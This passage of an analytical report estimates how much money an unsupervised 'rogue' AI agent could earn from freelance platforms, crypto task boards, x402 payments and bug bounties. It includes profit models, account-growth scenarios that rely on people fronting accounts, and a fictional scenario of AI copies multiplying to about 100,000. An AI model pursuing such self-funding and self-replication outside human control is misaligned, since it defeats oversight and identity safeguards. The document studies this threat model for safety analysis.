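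The feedback was even less useful. Posting a review typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, so anyone could cheaply improve or ruin a reputation. Depending on the blockchain, Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as apparently coordinated accounts. Without those accounts' reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little real activity. An honest agent therefore gains little from good reviews here, because a buyer can't easily tell them from fake ones.

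A judge's mistakes can hurt either the buyer or the worker. If a market's judge were as lenient as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge, buyers would pay for a lot of bad work and probably leave. A human buyer who judges the work may treat the worker unfairly. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 bounties on a marketplace where agents hire people. Buyers had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of these showed no worker in any of the available places. This is consistent with buyers engaging workers and then disappearing, but doesn't prove it. An unpaid freelancer on Upwork can at least complain to the company, whereas a worker on an open crypto market may know only the buyer's wallet address.

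### Task boards for agents

Rewards on these boards would cover an agent's computing costs for some work. Claw Earn has a minimum reward of 9 USDC and takes a 10% fee, which leaves the worker at least $8.10. In Kryukov and Petrov's tests, Fable 5.1 completed small programming tasks at an average cost of $1.29 per success, so an agent could make a good profit on tasks like those. It would lose money on a job that needed $50 of computing unless the reward was much higher than the minimum.

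TaskMarket's format is riskier for the worker. If ten equally good agents each spend $3 on a $20 task, each earns an average of $2 and so loses $1. The buyer receives ten attempts but pays for only one. Both humans and agents compete there. One competitor, Zhang, claims to be an AI in *Earn USDC Completing AI Agent Bounties on TaskMarket* and gives an ERC-8004 number instead of proof of identity.

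The main difficulty is that these markets seem to have very few tasks. *BountyBook* (patrulo, 2026), a listing from late February, includes an AI-written review that puts the board's total payouts at $2. An undated snapshot of Claw Earn showed one task waiting for its buyer to act. Both boards were new and may have grown since, but no independent measurement shows that either has.

### Agents that buy from agents

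In Virtuals Protocol's Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), agents sell services to each other through smart contracts that hold the payment until the job is done. A developer can register an agent with one line of code, according to a press release published by SalesTechStar, *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*. *Virtuals Protocol ACP* (Eren, 2025) describes transactions there as permissionless, meaning nobody has to approve them.

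BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Virtuals' agents had earned about $1.16 million in total revenue as of March 2026. More than 18,000 agents had completed 1.77 million jobs, for an average of about 66 cents per job and $64 per agent. The revenue was 0.24% of Virtuals' headline figure of $479 million in "agentic GDP", a measure Virtuals invented for the total output of its agents.

Even the $1.16 million may overstate what independent customers paid. In February, Virtuals began distributing up to $1 million a month to agents that sell services through ACP, so one month's subsidy could nearly equal everything the agents had ever earned. The subsidy isn't legitimate labour income, and Forkast points out that such incentives make it profitable to simulate trade. In a later post, BlockEden.xyz (2026) defends the figures on the grounds that buyers must lock up the payment before a job starts. This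 defence is weak because the lock-up shows that the money exists but not that the buyer and seller are different people.

Tokens linked to agents are a separate and mostly speculative source of money. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 AI-related crypto projects and examined ten investment agents in detail, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. The agents' treasuries still had over $30 million in unrealised gains, while people who held their tokens had lost $191.7 million. Most of the agents didn't trade on their own.

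### What x402 payments show

The best evidence on real sales comes from x402, a way for software to buy something from a website without an account. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, the buyer's program requests a paid item, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator then checks the payment and records it on the blockchain before the server delivers the item.

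x402 makes very small sales possible. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment company Stripe's standard US card fee as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a seller who charged ten cents by card would lose about 20 cents on each sale. With x402, an agent could offer a service such as translating a paragraph and charge for each use. It wouldn't have to send proposals, but buyers would have to find it.

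CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports that the x402 project's own website showed $24 million in payments over 30 days, while the analysis firm Allium counted about $3 million and another, Artemis, counted less than $2 million.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurement. It identifies 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, and traces the money between wallets. It classes a payment as fictitious if a wallet paid itself or the money stayed in a closed loop, and as internal if the wallets appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded them.

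| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a wallet with no known link | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Some internal payments may reflect real sales, because a company can hold wallets on behalf of its customers. Some payments in the last row may be fake, because tracing can miss a link. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for genuine trade, from $188,000 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money shown to have reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue from a wallet with no known link to that service.

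Fake payments are cheap to make because facilitators cover the network fees. Recording all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. A high number of payments is therefore very weak evidence of many customers.

The catalogue had more than 25,000 listings, but they belonged to only 811 wallets. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. Only 97 had earned at least $100. Pip earned $70 from two human buyers, which was more than most of these sellers had ever made.

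Nobody seems to have published a study of what agents on these markets keep after costs. The $3.96 is revenue, and renting a server for even a few days would probably have cost more. Many sellers may also be people or companies rather than agents.

*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found a median payment of $0.0012 on one x402 payment system on Base. At Fable 5.2's list price, that would pay for 30 output tokens, or about 20 words. Payments this small make sense for looking up a stored fact, but not for having a strong model write a report.

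Other measurements also suggest a small market. Visa put adjusted x402 volume since May 2025 at about $15 million. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a later estimate. In that analysis, about 4,000 wallets accounted for roughly 90% of the spending.

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to determine how many of the buyers were agents. His company, the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. About $154,000 to $1.9 million of that (0.6% to 7.5%) seemed to come from agents. The range is wide because an ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent. The test also relies on agents paying varying prices, so it may miss an agent that keeps buying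 the same service.

Hodge puts agents' current spending at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. If that is right, an agent on these markets can't rely on other agents as customers and has to sell to people and ordinary software.

### Audit contests and smart-contract bounties

A flaw in a smart contract can let a thief take all the money the contract controls, so projects that run these contracts pay well for early reports of flaws. Some hold audit contests, in which they put up a prize pool and open their code to anyone who registers. On Code4rena, one of the best-known contest platforms, the search for flaws usually lasted one to three weeks, and a judge then decided which findings were valid and how serious they were.

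The average Code4rena contest drew more than 100 researchers. API Evangelist's *Code4rena* counts 1,607 high-severity flaws in 512 audits, or about three per audit, so most entrants had little chance of finding one that nobody else found.

Code4rena's *Terms of Service* (2025) required prize winners to provide identity and tax information before payment, and those who didn't do so within 30 days lost their award. The terms limited each person to one account and banned AI agents and other automated tools from accessing the site without permission. A person could use AI to study the code, but Code4rena could suspend anyone who sent many low-quality reports, including what it called "LLM-generated nonsense".

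Code4rena announced in 2026 that it would close. Its clients and researchers can move to Immunefi, which runs bug bounties for crypto projects, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’*.

Immunefi has paid far more per report than the ordinary bounty platforms. In older figures from The Block, 641 reports of critical flaws earned $88.3 million, an average of about $138,000 each, while the other 2,396 paid reports averaged about $5,200. The average payout for a critical flaw would cover the $526-a-day server in the earlier example for almost nine months, but critical flaws attract the most skilled competitors.

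Bug hunters may have to identify themselves to receive these rewards, even though they are paid in cryptocurrency. Immunefi's *Rules* ban false identity information and multiple accounts, and hunters who don't supply the required information may lose their payment. Requirements differ between programmes. Polygon Labs, for example, asks for a passport, place of residence and wallet address, according to its Immunefi programme page. Immunefi's rules also ban AI-generated reports that don't explain how a flaw affects the project, but apparently allow complete ones.

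A rogue agent would therefore have much the same trouble collecting a reward here as on ordinary bounty platforms, which have also become stricter. HackerOne now requires hunters to verify their identity before submitting a report to a paid programme, according to its *Navigating the AI Wave*.

### Too few buyers

An unsupervised agent that can't hold an Upwork account can still work in markets without identity checks, but these offer much less money. Clients spend about $10 million a day on Upwork. The highest estimate of genuine x402 trade on Base is about $72,000 a day, and the payments that can be shown to have reached catalogued services total about $670 a day. An agent that won all of those payments could have rented the $526-a-day server and had $144 a day left for everything else.

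Demand doesn't seem to be growing steadily either. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that x402 volume fell about 77% from its peak, although the number of payments later recovered to 2.89 million a month. At an average of 52 cents each, they total about $1.5 million a month, including fake payments.

An agent could try to find its own customers and use these systems only to collect the money, but most of the agents told to earn money failed to find anyone who wanted to buy. Many clients would also have to learn to pay in cryptocurrency and accept that they might have nobody to pursue if the work was bad.

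## How fast the money could accumulate

Suppose an agent with one freelance account sends 100 proposals in a month, at $1 each, and 5% of them win a $200 job. If clients accept 41% of the work, the agent earns $410. It has $369 after a 10% platform fee, and $269 after paying for its proposals but before paying for computing.

| Inference cost per job | Monthly income |
|---|---|
| $10 | $219 |
| $50 | $19 |
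| $150 | −$481 |

Only the acceptance rate and the price come from the Remote Labor Index. The other inputs are assumptions, though $50 and $150 match the spending caps that the Center for AI Safety set in July.

A job probably costs the agent between $10 and $150 to complete, but nobody has published the actual figure for the newest model. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task for Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of general benchmarks. At that cost, the agent would earn $136 a month. But freelance projects are a different kind of work, and quality depends partly on spending. Anthropic labels the 41.3% score a "high effort" result, and the Center for AI Safety found in July that using its critic agent made it possible to get better work from a larger budget. The $219 in the first row therefore assumes the best measured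 quality at a cost that may be too low to achieve it.

The 5% win rate is also optimistic. On Freelancer.com, the average proposal had at most a 1.6% chance of winning. At 1.6%, the agent would earn $2 a month if computing cost $10 a job and lose $62 a month if it cost $50.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the $50 version, in which the agent earns $19 a month, and changes one input at a time.

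| Change | Monthly income |
|---|---|
| Price or acceptance rate doubles | $388 |
| Inference cost halves | $144 |
| Win rate doubles | $138 |
| Cost of a proposal halves | $69 |
| Platform charges no fee | $60 |
| Number of proposals doubles | $38 |

Higher prices and acceptance rates have the largest effect because they raise revenue without adding any cost. Sending more proposals has the smallest effect because the average profit on each one is very small.

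Better models can raise the acceptance rate and may lower the inference cost, but even if clients accepted all the work and computing were free, the agent would earn only $800 a month from its 100 proposals. To earn more, it would have to win more jobs or better-paid ones.

The agent could earn much more from better-paid jobs. The average price in the index is $632.60, more than three times the median of $200. At the average price, the agent would earn $817 a month if computing cost $50 per job, and $317 if it cost $150. This assumes that it wins large projects as often as small ones. A seller with five jobs a month would usually miss the rare, very expensive projects that raise the average, so it would earn less than this in most months. Mazeika and colleagues note, though, that most of the projects they could date were up to five years old and that they didn't adjust the prices for inflation,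 so the same work might cost more today.

The price could also fall because agents are good at the work. Mazeika and colleagues track how much a buyer would save by using an AI for every project it can complete more cheaply than a person, a measure they call "autoflation". If two projects cost $200 each and an AI can do one of them for $50, the total falls from $400 to $250, or by 37.5%. The agent keeps that $150 as profit only if the client still pays the human price, and any discount for the client reduces the agent's profit by the same amount.

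Running more copies doesn't help an agent that has too few clients. At 45 minutes a task, one copy working without a break could do 960 tasks a month. If it has only five jobs, it could finish them in under four hours and then have nothing to do for the rest of the month.

### Three cases over two years

An agent could still grow by spending its profits on more accounts. The three cases below all start with $1,500, which pays for five accounts at $300 each. The $300 covers 100 proposals a month for the first three months, when an account collects reviews but earns nothing. After that, each account sends 100 proposals a month at $1 each and pays a 10% fee. The agent spends all its profits on new accounts until it reaches a limit set by how many people are willing to hold them. It then only replaces accounts that close.

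| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate, year one | 41% | 41% | 82% |
| Acceptance rate, year two | 41% | 82% | 82% |
| Price, year one | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Price, year two | $100 | $100 | $150 |
| Inference cost per job | $50 | $25 | $10 |
| Monthly closure risk per account | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Maximum number of accounts | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

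These assumptions give the following results. The figures are averages, so a real agent could do better or lose all its accounts early.

| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit per earning account, year one | $19 | $144 | $1,276 |
| Monthly profit per earning account, year two | −$166 | $144 | $907 |
| Earning accounts in month 24 | 0 | 30 | 857 |
| Total profit in month 24 | $0 | $4,300 | $778,000 |
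| Total profit over two years, before buying accounts | $210 | $33,000 | $8.5 million |

In the low case, the agent loses most of its money. An average account would earn only about $49 before it closed, according to the account-survival formula, which is too little to justify buying another for $300. When prices halve in the second year, every job loses money and the agent stops.

In the middle case, acceptance doubles and price halves, so profit per account stays at $144. The business starts slowly and has only six earning accounts after a year. Once it is growing steadily, it roughly doubles every five and a half months. At the end of the two years, it still hasn't reached its limit of 100 accounts, and it has no cash because it has spent all of its profits on new accounts.

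In the high case, the agent reaches 1,000 accounts at the start of the second year. Its income stops growing a few months later, when the last of these accounts finish collecting reviews. After paying for accounts, it has about $8 million left.

All three cases leave out some costs, including payments to the people whose names are on the accounts. In the middle case, paying each of them $144 a month would take the whole profit, and few people would risk their identity for less. The high case could pay them several hundred dollars each, but it needs 1,000 such people and about 50 replacements a month. By the lowest official estimate, the North Korean government recruited and managed not many more than 1,000 workers.

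Another is the cost of idle hardware. The three cases assume that the agent pays for computing by the job, but a rogue agent that rented the server in the earlier example would pay about $15,800 every month, whether or not it had work. Even in month 24 of the middle case, its profit and computing budget together come to about $8,000, so it would have gone bankrupt long before then. In the high case, the agent could eventually pay for the server, but it would need other money to survive the first several months.

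### Compared with an AI company

At the end of the high case, clients would be paying the agent about $12.7 million a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 and its revenue per employee as more than $6.6 million over the 12 months to September 2026. That works out to roughly $35 billion in revenue, nearly 2,800 times the agent's.

Revenue alone doesn't cover a leading AI company's computing costs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Boston 25 News).

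A rogue agent wouldn't need to match that to be dangerous. Renting a smaller cluster of 10,000 H100 processors at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $658,000 a day, or $240 million a year. The entire two-year profit in the high case would pay for 13 days of that, and the profit in the middle case would pay for one eight-processor server for about two months.

### The case for fast accumulation

People who expect agents to accumulate money quickly point out that copies can work day and night, that their work is improving fast and that a small income can pay for something larger. The most detailed version is the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario by Ånestrand (2025) in *AI 2027*. In it, someone releases a capable open model in mid-2026, and people send out copies with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. The copies spend most of their income on computing and multiply.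 By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue AIs, 70% of them devoted to making money. A stolen, more capable model then replaces most of them, and the population grows to about a million in early 2027.

There is no public sign of a rogue population near 100,000 agents. The closest in number are the 77,508 agents on iLands, but they run on a company's platform, and their owners still buy most of their tokens. The scenario describes what its author thinks could happen, so a missed date doesn't refute the mechanism. But the scenario doesn't separate legal from illegal income, and honest freelancing probably couldn't support such a population. If each of the 70,000 money-makers needed one H100 full time, their computing would cost $138 million a month, about 45% of everything clients spend on Upwork.

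The argument from copying is stronger for large projects than for small jobs. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes a demonstration in which more than 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing code, and produced a working prototype of an operating system. A seller that could organise copies this well might do in a week what takes a human team months, and charge far more than $200. However, an Anthropic engineer assigned the project, so the agents didn't have to find a buyer or persuade one to trust them.

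Demand for AI labour can also grow much faster than the freelance market suggests. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Financial Express reports that its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. This is probably the best evidence for the fast view, because it shows that satisfied buyers of AI work can increase their orders many times over. An agent with a few such clients could earn more than the income formula allows. In the $25 version of the first example, a repeat job would bring in $48.80 on average with no proposal to pay for, so ten repeat jobs a month would add $488 to the account's $144.

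But an agent whose clients reject 59% of its work is unlikely to get many repeat orders. Anthropic's customers also have a contract with a known company. A rogue agent could not offer clients anything similar, though a person with good business contacts could, and might do much better than any of the three cases.

The arithmetic supports the idea that a small income can seed a larger one. If income in the middle case kept doubling every five and a half months unimpeded, it would equal all current spending on Upwork after another six and a half years. People disagree about how soon something would slow this growth.

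### The case for slow accumulation

The slow view is that demand, identity and competition cap the total, however capable the agents become. In the high case, for example, lowering the limit from 1,000 accounts to 100 reduces two-year profit from $8.5 million to about $1.3 million, even though the agent is just as good at the work.

Competition could reduce the total further. At the high case's costs and quality, an account makes a profit at any price above about $27 a job. Other sellers renting the same model could push the price towards that level, and the large profits in the table would last only while the agent stayed ahead of them. The high case assumes the price falls by only a quarter in two years, which would be surprising if many sellers had agents this good.

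Another argument for slow growth is that building a business is itself a long task. One economic model of self-supporting agents, from early 2026, estimates the chance of completing a task of length *t* as

0.5^((t/T)^k)

Here *T* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *k* is 1, every additional hour carries the same risk of failure, and a lower *k* means the risk falls as the task goes on. The model sets *k* at 0.7 and allows 160 hours for setting up a freelance business and finding clients. An agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would complete about 16% of 160-hour ones. Ten independent attempts would give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

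The same model gives an optimistic estimate for the next stage, in which an agent with a second AI to check its work could earn $2 million to $3 million a year. The agent would still fail at most of its own month-long plans, so it would struggle to expand. The income depends on about nine steady clients who pay $6,000 for each week's worth of work. Clients who spend that much would normally want to know who they were hiring, and the model doesn't include a way for an agent without an identity to satisfy them. The estimate is based on assumptions, and no agent has earned anything like that much.

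The reliability formula may not suit freelance work well either, because success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. The formula may apply better to running a business, where an early mistake such as sending spam can ruin everything that follows. But a second attempt at a business has to deal with the closed accounts and annoyed clients left by the first, so retries aren't independent and the 83% is probably too high.

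The strongest reason to expect slow growth is that the inputs improving fastest soon stop limiting income. Acceptance rates can double only once more, and computing already costs less than a tenth of revenue in the high case. The win rate, the number of accounts and the price all depend on other people, and a better model may not improve them much. All three must go well at once to reach the high case, but expensive computing and frequent closures are enough to produce the low case. Even the middle case assumes more success than agents had in any trial where they had to find their own customers.

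An important exception is an agent far better than anything its competitors could rent, which could charge more than $200 a job and win a larger share of its bids. If it charged $2,000 a job and the high case's other assumptions held, each account would make about $14,600 a month, and 857 earning accounts would bring in about $150 million a year. That is a significant sum, though it would pay for only about seven and a half months of the 10,000-processor cluster. Clients would also have to award more than 100,000 jobs a year at that price to sellers they knew little about.

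An agent might make money faster through crime or by running a business that employs other people, but neither would show whether it could get rich by doing work itself for clients who willingly paid.
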